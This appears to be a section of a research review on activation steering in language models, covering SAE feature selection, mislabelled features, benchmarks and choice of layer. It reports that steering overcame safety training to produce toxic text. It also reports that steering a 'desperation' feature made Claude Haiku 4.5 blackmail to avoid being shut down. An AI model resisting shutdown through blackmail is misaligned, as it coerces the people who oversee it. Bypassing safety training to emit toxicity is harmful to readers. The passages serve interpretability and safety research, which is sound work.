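The studies above used benchmarks with fixed answers or judged the text by its style. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models that were summarising documents, so the output could be checked against a source. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each property they steered, they built a vector by subtraction from 100 pairs of texts and added it at −5 to 5 times its natural length.

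Steering changed the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries as intended. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary produced 0.27. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The summaries first began to include invented facts that suited the steering. For example, steering toward a more positive tone added good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words related to the target. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with reading level, probably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing what happened, but an upbeat summary of a grim article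 needs some good news.

The usual way of choosing a strength can miss the invented facts, because the *AxBench* rubric doesn't check accuracy. A strength that looks safe by this rubric may already be making the model less truthful. Automatic metrics can miss this too, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

Toxicity was harder to induce and usually appeared only above a strength of 2, where the summaries were often just toxic words repeated in a loop. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector could overcome only by pushing the activations far outside their normal range. When they also asked for toxic language in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B produced it at moderate strengths without completely breaking down.

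Combining a prompt with steering also helped with the other properties. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. The combination gave the best balance between control and quality. However, it makes a reproduction harder to interpret, because the prompt may account for most of the effect. A researcher who uses both should report the effect of each alone.

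Braun and colleagues also tried steering only when it seemed necessary. At each token, they checked how far the activations already pointed towards the target, and added nothing if this exceeded the average for positive training examples. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the intended effect.

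## Choosing which feature to steer

Louapre found the Eiffel Tower feature by searching Neuronpedia's labels, which is a common way to start. A label describes the texts that activate a feature, while the effect of steering depends on what the later layers do when the feature's direction gets stronger. The label matched the steering effect well for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but often it doesn't, and a reproduction that picks the wrong feature can fail even with a suitable model, layer and strength.

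### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A feature's encoder vector determines which tokens activate it, and researchers steer by adding its decoder vector, $\mathbf{d}$. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so $\mathbf{d}$ should match something in the residual stream whenever the feature is active. But this training doesn't measure how the model uses that information.

Adding $a\,\mathbf{d}$ at one layer changes the scores for the next token by about

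$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx a\,W_U\,\mathbf{d} + W_U\,\Delta_{\text{later}},$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the last layer's output into token scores, and $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ is the total change in what the later layers add to the residual stream. The formula ignores the final rescaling. Researchers can calculate the first term from the weights alone, a technique known as the logit lens, and list the tokens that the feature directly promotes. The second term depends on the prompt, so they have to run the model to find it. A label written from activating texts is based on neither term.

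A feature that is active on one word may help the model predict the next word, so its effect can differ from its label. For example, a feature for "primary" made a model repeat "school".

Two features can also look the same but have different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two such features in a model asked for the colour of grass. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the MLPs' output. Both were in the middle layers and active on the same token of the question. Both were also usually active on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

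The second feature was connected to later features for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the feature does affect what the model writes about green, but only in a context that was not apparent from its activating texts or promoted tokens.

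To see how often such information helps, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that worked, and converted its position in the ranking to a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last):

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{position} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}.$$

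| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the activating texts hardly helped. In a group of four, ranking with these texts alone would put the right feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing and 2.1 with all three kinds of information. The researchers deliberately chose features that look alike, and ten groups is a small sample, so labels are probably more useful in general. But anyone who searches Neuronpedia for a common subject will face a similar choice among features with nearly identical labels.

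The choice of feature can change what researchers conclude about behaviour from a steering experiment. Goel and colleagues tested several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one feature led it to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect, so an outside researcher who tried only one of those would have reported a null result. The effective feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

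### The coffee feature in Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues on an open model, then looked for cases where the method fails. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with one Llama Scope SAE for each of its 32 layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features, about a thousandth as many as Anthropic's largest. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels.

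Under a two-part definition by the philosopher Freiesleben, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input and changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. A feature can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

Ronge and colleagues' main example is a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and it did the same in German and Japanese translations. It did not activate on some specialist terms, including "portafilter" and "crema". The researchers then wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both the highest and the average activation rose with each level.

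Steering with the feature also worked. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model continued with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee at a coefficient of 2. A coefficient of −2 steered the model away from coffee. When the prompt described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the unsteered model called it "100% Arabica coffee", while the steered model called it "100% natural" and then described something like a protein supplement.

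Three abstract features behaved as their labels suggested. At a coefficient of 10, a feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one. At 15, a feature for hypothetical phrases filled the answers with "would have", and a third feature turned an explanation of photosynthesis into a labelled list.

These results reproduce the basic finding on a different model with a much smaller SAE. The coffee test was fairly easy, though, because people often name coffee as their favourite drink, so weak steering may have been enough. Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge when asked how to spend $10, a question much less related to the steered feature.

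The coefficients are also hard to compare with those in other studies because Ronge and colleagues describe their operation inconsistently. They say they multiply the feature's existing output, which is scaling, but their list of settings describes a coefficient multiplied by the feature's vector, which is adding. The results fit adding better, since scaling could not have made the model mention coffee unless the prompt already activated the feature.

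### When the label is wrong

A feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues steered it at −20 on a prompt about people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin and the steered model wrote about a casket, so steering had suppressed the word without changing the meaning.

The feature labeled "coffee" is consistently active on "coff", and suppressing it stops the model from writing "coff". The label is wrong, probably because "coffee" is by far the most common word that begins this way. Another feature, supposedly for Morocco, responds to the letters "mor", so it is also active on "morsel" and "morals". A researcher can catch such errors by testing a feature on unrelated words with similar spelling and on differently spelled words with the same meaning.

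In a third case, the label was too narrow. The feature "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on "exposure" in the photographic sense. Steering it at −10 removed the word from a passage about camera settings and removed any mention of protective equipment from an answer about chemistry experiments. Either the feature combines several meanings of "exposure", or it represents the word itself.

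Similar labels also made it hard to choose among features. Layer 18 has five features related to coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the one about café culture, and measured how strongly all five features responded. They adjusted the scores for how strongly each feature usually activates. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each list would get its highest score from the feature it was written for.

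| Words chosen to fit | Score of the matching feature | Feature with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences (3.38) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | The matching feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture (1.81) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | The matching feature |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms (4.16) |

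That happened with only two of the five lists, and one would be expected by chance. This doesn't prove that the features are interchangeable, because the test used words and short phrases without surrounding text. The wine and coffee feature, for example, responded to what follows "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" alone, so it was unlikely to do well on a list of words. Another feature, in layer 17, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Someone choosing a feature should therefore test it in full sentences, including some with the right context and the wrong subject.

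Across layers, more than 150 labels mention coffee. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label but differ in the text that activates them and in their steering effects. Each layer's SAE was a separate network, so there was no reason for them to match. The phrase "we steered the coffee feature" therefore doesn't identify the feature. Reproducing the result requires the feature's layer, its number and the name of the SAE.

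### Features that are almost always active

Some features were active on more than 90% of tokens. One labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on almost 97%, far too often for a feature specific to climate change. The Eiffel Tower feature was active on 0.007%. Labels can be misleading in this way because the labelling model is given a selection of texts that activate the feature, without information about how often it is active elsewhere. Neuronpedia lists how often each feature is active, so the worst cases are quick to rule out.

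Other features were extremely active on the start-of-text token, where one for monetary values reached 156. That feature could still steer the model towards its labelled subject, though Ronge and colleagues found the output somewhat more erratic. Anthropic's practice is to set steering strength as a multiple of a feature's maximum activation. Ten times the maximum here would be 1,560, based on a token that has nothing to do with money, so the maximum should be taken from ordinary tokens.

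### Tennis, soccer and a robin

Ronge and colleagues also found that steering with some features produced unexpected results. The unsteered model completed the prompt "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Steering with the only tennis feature in layer 16 at a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and the text later mentioned basketball but not tennis. At a coefficient of 2, the answer was tennis, and the text named Serena Williams and Roger Federer.

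Similarly, a feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, but at 6 and 8 the model first mentioned hot tea. At 8, its grammar also began to break down. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon.

The tennis result may be less strange than it looks, because a direction for tennis probably overlaps with directions for other sports. If the model gave baseball only a slightly higher probability than soccer, a little steering could have made soccer more likely than baseball before tennis became the most likely answer. Ronge and colleagues sampled text at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed seed, so their examples don't show how likely each sport was. Measuring the probabilities of "baseball", "soccer" and "tennis" at several coefficients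 would show whether tennis became steadily more likely as steering increased.

The direction may also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. This shows that a direction can have several meanings, at least when someone has optimised it to. It doesn't show that the tennis feature behaves this way, since SAE training has no such goal, but it is a good reason to test a feature at more than one strength before deciding what it does.

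### How much the failures prove

Ronge and colleagues reproduced features that respond to recognisable concepts, activation that increases with relevance, and steering that changes the subject as expected. They did not find that labels reliably predict these effects across features, prompts and strengths. They conclude that researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what changing it does.

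The study acknowledges that its examples were not randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate what share of features have misleading labels. It argues that for safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are concerning. That seems right for someone who wants to control a deployed model with SAE features, but a researcher deciding whether to trust a particular label needs to know how often labels are misleading. Testing 100 randomly chosen features would estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points.

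The set-up may also have made failures more common. An SAE with 32,768 features per layer must have broader or cruder features than one with 34 million, and a better labelling model given more varied texts might have detected the coffins. But Anthropic's successes were also chosen examples. Ronge and colleagues point out that companies tend to showcase the most interpretable features without making clear how many are less interpretable.

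In a footnote to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how much switching off a feature would change the model's answer. Attribution, which estimates a feature's effect on the output with little compute, was a much better predictor than the feature's activation. So even in the model with the Golden Gate feature, the most active features were not necessarily the ones that most affected the answer.

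### AxBench: do SAE features steer well?

*AxBench*, the source of the three-score rubric, is a larger test of features chosen by their labels. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to steer Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards each one, at two layers in each model. The SAE method therefore had a feature for every concept, but where a label was wrong, it used the wrong feature.

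For the methods that need training data, a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. LoRA trained a small set of extra weights on these examples, and the subtraction method (DiffMean in the benchmark) computed a steering vector from them. Scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
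| LoRA | Extra weights trained on the examples | 0.615 |
| Subtraction | A vector computed from the examples | 0.239 |
| SAE | The feature whose label is the concept | 0.165 |

Prompting did best, as it had in Louapre's test. Each answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so the very low SAE average means that at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered answers at least partly contained the concept, addressed the request and were readable. For subtraction, the limit is 23.9%. Louapre's feature averaged 0.44 with basic steering, so a carefully chosen feature can do much better than the average one in *AxBench*, although Louapre used a different model and tested only one very concrete concept.

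Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels for the low score. They also tried ignoring the labels and picking the feature whose activation best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. This should fix the coffin problem, since a feature for "coff" would be a poor detector of coffee. But these features steered slightly worse than the ones chosen by label, which suggests that inaccurate labels were only part of the problem.

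### Choosing features by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, from May 2025, offers an explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. It defines a score for each role, and both scores use the tokens that the logit lens lists for the feature:

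- The input score is the extent to which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature also appear in that list.
- The output score is how much the listed tokens rise in the model's predictions, in both probability and rank, when a researcher amplifies the feature.

The "primary" feature would have a low input score because it does not promote the word that activates it. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features were high on both scores, so a feature chosen for its clear activating texts will often have little effect on the output.

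Removing the features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. If the average SAE score in *AxBench* improved by the same factor, it would rise from 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.50, which is better than subtraction but below LoRA and far below prompting. In a direct comparison on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the filtered features did better than every other method that edits activations at layer 31, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20.

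At least some features with high output scores promote a concept rather than just making the model repeat the listed tokens. In the examples with high scores for both roles, the top listed tokens did not appear in the steered text.

Filtering removes bad features but doesn't improve them. *AxBench* provides one feature for each concept, so if that feature fails the test, the researcher has to find another or give up on the concept. This matters a lot to someone reproducing a result about a particular concept, such as sycophancy or desperation, but hardly matters to someone who just wants to demonstrate steering and can pick a concept that works.

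Selecting a feature by its effect can also exaggerate the result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 features on ten prompts each, and every feature has a true success rate of 20%. The best one will appear to succeed about 45% of the time by luck. O'Brien and colleagues ran this risk when they chose a refusal feature using prompts from their test set. Choosing the feature on one set of prompts and reporting its effect on another avoids this problem.

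### Splitting and combining features

Ronge and colleagues considered whether their five coffee features came from feature splitting, the tendency of larger SAEs to divide one concept among several features. They thought the features' activations overlapped too much for the labels to tell the features apart. Comparing the features' decoder directions would be a more direct check for steering, since those are what the researcher adds to the model's activations.

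If a concept is split across several features, ranking features by a statistic and taking the top few may leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested ranking features by how closely their activation is associated with the target behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, the top-ranked features were not the most effective set. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the behaviour from activations. Features that pointed in a similar direction to the probe tended to steer about equally well, including some that the ranking had missed. The researchers suggest adding these missed features to the selection.

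Combining features barely helped Louapre, but it worked well for the refusal features in Phi-3. Hewitt trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated task. This may be rare in practice, since those vectors were trained to do it, but a combined vector needs its own test even if each feature has already passed one.

### The May 2026 rebuttal

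Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested a different way of choosing and labelling features on *AxBench*. Their supervised pipeline uses labelled examples, as LoRA and subtraction do. With the features it selected and relabelled, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA. The features themselves come from ordinary SAE training, so this is strong evidence that poor selection caused much of the original failure.

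When only its feature-interpretation steps were used, the pipeline still picked features whose effects matched their new labels surprisingly well. So a feature's description can predict its effect if it is written the right way. The experiments also suggested that an SAE does not need to be very sparse for this kind of steering to work, contrary to earlier research. Many existing collections include SAEs with different numbers of active features per token, so their users may have more SAEs to choose from than they thought.

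The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels lowered the SAE score. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal and claim to have come close to LoRA's score, which was well below that of prompting. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* likewise attributes only part of the poor result to feature selection. None of this evidence shows that SAE steering is the best way to get a model to mention a concept.

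The rebuttal's supervised pipeline also loses one of the main attractions of SAEs, their ability to find unexpected concepts without labelled examples. Somebody has to name the concept first and collect examples of it, and with those examples a researcher could compute a subtraction vector in minutes. The SAE may still give a better vector, as the comparison between LoRA's and subtraction's scores in *AxBench* suggests.

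### Features that another SAE might not have

A selection method can only choose from the features in the SAE's dictionary, and those depend partly on the seed, the number that determines the random values the SAE starts training from. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds don't learn the same features, according to *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*

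Two SAEs trained the same way can learn different features. A direct reproduction avoids this problem by using the same published SAE, but the problem still limits what the result means. If a feature for deception appears in only one of the two SAEs, it may depend on the SAE as much as on the model. A researcher with the resources should look for a matching feature in a second SAE and check that it has the same effect. A quicker check is to compute a subtraction vector for the concept and see whether it points in a similar direction to the feature and changes the output in a similar way.

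The concept may also be missing from the dictionary. The same post describes work from 2024 by Kissane and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a chat model using the base model's pretraining text. The SAEs did not find the direction that makes the chat model refuse requests, although the direction exists in the model. Pretraining text contains few examples of an assistant refusing anything, so an SAE trained on it is unlikely to learn a feature for refusal. An SAE trained on conversations is a better choice for finding refusal, sycophancy or other habits of chat assistants.

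An SAE may lack a feature for a concept partly because it is too small, as the missing London boroughs showed, but a larger SAE may not solve the problem. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs are often incomplete and that their features can be broken down into smaller ones. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Subtraction is then the obvious alternative, provided the researcher can write examples of the concept.

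### Steering with ordinary neurons

In November 2026, researchers reported that it may be possible to do without an SAE. Each MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Neuron $j$ has an activation $m_j$, which depends on the text, and a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_j$, which is part of the model's weights. The MLP adds

$$\sum_j m_j\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

to the residual stream. So $\mathbf{w}_j$ is already a direction that the model uses to change its own activations, and a researcher can add it as a steering vector without training anything.

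Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because many respond to several unrelated subjects, which was one reason for inventing SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons look more orderly when judged by what they add to the output. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool, where the answer is John the Ripper, and on a prompt about who wrote a Gospel, where the answer is John. An automated description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative on both prompts, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its vector. Adding the vector would make the name less likely, so a test of any neuron should include both signs.

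In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as steering vectors in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and the output words that the Jacobian lens associates with them. These neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text. This fits the distinction between input and output features, since a good steering vector need not be a good detector.

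Goodfire has made a broader case for neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neither result is about steering, but if most neurons have one main job, a neuron for a given purpose should be easier to find.

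Larger models may still spread their computation across more neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in error within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Suppressing a single neuron may therefore have little effect, even if amplifying it steers well, because a researcher can amplify it far beyond its normal activation.

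Neurons are useful for a reproduction because everyone with the same model has the same ones, regardless of which SAE they use or its random seed. They still have to be chosen well. Shone and Dunlap chose theirs partly by what they add to the output, so their result doesn't show that neurons chosen only by their activating texts would steer as well.

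## Choosing the layer

Most steering experiments use a layer near the middle of the model. In the first layers, a token's vector mostly describes the token itself, so there may be no abstract concept to strengthen yet. In the last layers, the vector mostly describes the next token, so steering may just make the model repeat a word. Steering also depends on later layers to process the change, and near the end of the model few layers remain to turn "Eiffel Tower" into a paragraph about Paris.

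*SAEs Are Good for Steering* provides some evidence for this, based on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to promote the same tokens that activated them, and amplifying them barely affected the output. In the last third, amplifying a feature made the model more likely to write the tokens the feature promoted, which no longer matched the tokens that activated it. Features in between scored low on both measures. They could still steer well, because the output score counts only the tokens a feature promotes directly and misses its effects through later layers.

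Results from *AxBench* are less clear. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, vectors made by subtraction scored higher at layer 20 (0.322) than at layer 31 (0.158), as the middle-layer rule predicts. But when *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reran the benchmark with unfiltered SAE features, layer 31 scored higher (0.387) than layer 20 (0.293).

### Exceptions to the middle-layer rule

Billa found an exception to the middle-layer rule when steering models to change a one-word factual answer, such as from London to Paris. Steering at the middle layer had no effect in Gemma 2 2B or OLMo 2 1B, but layer 22 worked in Gemma and layer 13 in OLMo. In Gemma, applying the output layer to the activations never gave the right answer before layer 16, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B was suitable for steering refusal. It makes sense that late layers work for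 facts, since a one-word answer needs little further processing. The middle-layer rule is probably better suited to topics and behaviours that develop over several sentences.

The layer where a probe detects a concept most accurately may not be the best layer to steer, although choosing it is another common shortcut. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. The best steering layer was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best probing layer ranged from 29% to 100%. They report that steering the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was about 26 times as effective as steering the best probing layer, 27, but this compares steering four layers with steering one. Steering layer 18 alone raised the measured probability of joy by 0.152, about seven times the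 0.021 at layer 27. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero.

The number of layers steered may matter as much as their position. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a single early layer disappeared within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour, but the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the output. This somewhat supports Hong's suggestion that steering only one layer of Llama weakened the emotion result.

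### Da Silva and colleagues' test of 36 models

The largest comparison across models is from 2025. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that earlier researchers had tried on only a few models:

- DoLa compares the next-token probabilities at the final layer with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It is meant to make answers more factual.
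- Function vectors summarise a task, such as giving a word's opposite. The researcher shows the model examples of the task, averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for it, and adds their sum to the residual stream on a prompt without examples.
- Task vectors also come from a prompt with examples, but the researcher copies the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and uses it to replace the vector at that layer on a prompt without examples.

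Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa relies on the right answer gaining probability gradually through the layers, but in many models the right and wrong answers rose suddenly at the same layer. They also found that the original scoring favoured long answers. After they corrected this, Llama 7B's score with DoLa on another TruthfulQA measure fell from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa.

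For the other two methods, they used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They tried every layer and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy.

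| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The full search tried up to eight attention-head counts and eight strengths at each layer. For a 32-layer model with 1,024 heads, that is 2,048 combinations, tested on only 50 word pairs per task. Reporting the best of so many results favours the method, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

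The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so someone who tried a single layer could easily miss the effect. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Chat training tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including their numbers of layers and heads, but found nothing that explained which models responded.

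The tasks mostly had one-word answers, and none of the three methods is the same as adding an SAE feature, so these success rates don't apply directly to a Golden Gate experiment. But they show that a layer can work in one model and be a poor choice in another, even for the same task.

### Relative depth and missing SAEs

Hong took "about two-thirds of the way through" Claude to mean layer 21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, the same fraction gives layer 84. If "about two-thirds" means anywhere from 60% to 70%, there are three candidate layers in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. Layer 84 also leaves 42 layers to process the steered activations, compared with 11 after layer 21 in the smaller model. Researchers don't know whether the fraction or the number of remaining layers matters more, so copying a relative depth is a guess. Activations usually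 grow with depth, so changing the layer also means adjusting the steering strength.

SAE users often have less choice of layer. The Goodfire SAEs, for instance, cover only layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B (59% of its depth) and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B (63%), so experiments with them can't compare features from different layers of the same model.

Researchers can use an SAE's directions at a layer other than the one it was trained on, because all layers share the residual stream. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, took directions from Goodfire's layer 50 SAE and added them at layer 33, because this gave better results. But the SAE was not trained on activations from layer 33, so its labels may not describe what those directions represent there.

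The choice of layer also makes McKenzie and colleagues' main comparison harder to interpret. They steered five models towards irrelevant subjects and counted how often each model explicitly restarted its answer and improved it. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of its answers, and the other four in less than 1%. They steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%, and the 70B model had far more layers left in which to recover. They say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training, and the layer is another possible explanation. Vectors made without an SAE gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so the borrowed SAE directions are probably not the cause.

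Researchers who need to steer at a particular layer can choose a model with SAEs at every layer, such as Gemma 3, or make a vector by subtracting activations.

### Predicting a good layer

Several 2026 papers describe attempts to choose the layer from the activations used to make the steering vector, without testing every layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the separation measure $d'$, which Braun had used to predict which sets of questions would be easy to steer. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour.

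On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search, with only five runs. Trying the top three layers gave 97% with 15 runs. For free text, the top layer gave 89% and the top three gave 100% when the researchers made the vector by averaging activations over the whole answer, but 33% and 90% when they used only its last token. Choosing the layer by $d'$ sometimes failed. On the multiple-choice hallucination test, steering raised Llama's score from 36% to 80% at the best layer, but only to 48% at the layer with the highest $d'$.

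*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a closely related separation measure. The paper compares it with choosing layers at random and with its own method, which prefers layers where the differences between paired examples are more spread out, as measured by the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting the differences. The table shows the average probability of the target answer across six personality traits when steering one layer.

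| Model | No steering | Random layer | Highest separation | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.2% |

Choosing the layer by separation did worse than choosing at random in three of the five models, and in Qwen2.5 3B it did worse than not steering. The two papers may disagree because Hundia and colleagues tuned the steering strength at each layer, while Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 1. They also took activations from different tokens. Hundia and colleagues did not include random layers in their main comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the 83% came from choosing by $d'$ and how much from many layers working fairly well.

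The best layer can also depend on the prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, repeated part of Tan and colleagues' experiment on the same two chat models, but found the best layer for each question separately. On average, a question's best layer was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B. Using each question's best layer increased steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer required testing every layer on the question itself. When they trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, the gains were 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen.

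Steering several layers makes the search much larger. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that testing fixed sets of three took 992,000 steered runs per configuration. For a reproduction, a single layer or a range chosen in advance is easier to test and report.

### The statistical cost of searching

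Suppose a researcher tries 15 layers at five strengths each, and tests each of the 75 combinations for a significant effect at the usual 5% level. Even if steering does nothing, about four will pass by chance, since $75 \times 0.05 = 3.75$. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{75} \approx 0.98.$$

A researcher who reports only the best combination of layer and strength will almost certainly find something to report and will probably overestimate its effect, as in a search over strengths alone.

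Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results on the same prompts, so the tests are not independent. This lowers the chance of getting any false positives, but those that occur tend to appear in groups, so three adjacent layers that all seem to work are weaker evidence than three separate experiments.

One solution is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.067% here. Detecting the same effect with the same reliability then takes about 2.3 times as many prompts. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the results are correlated.

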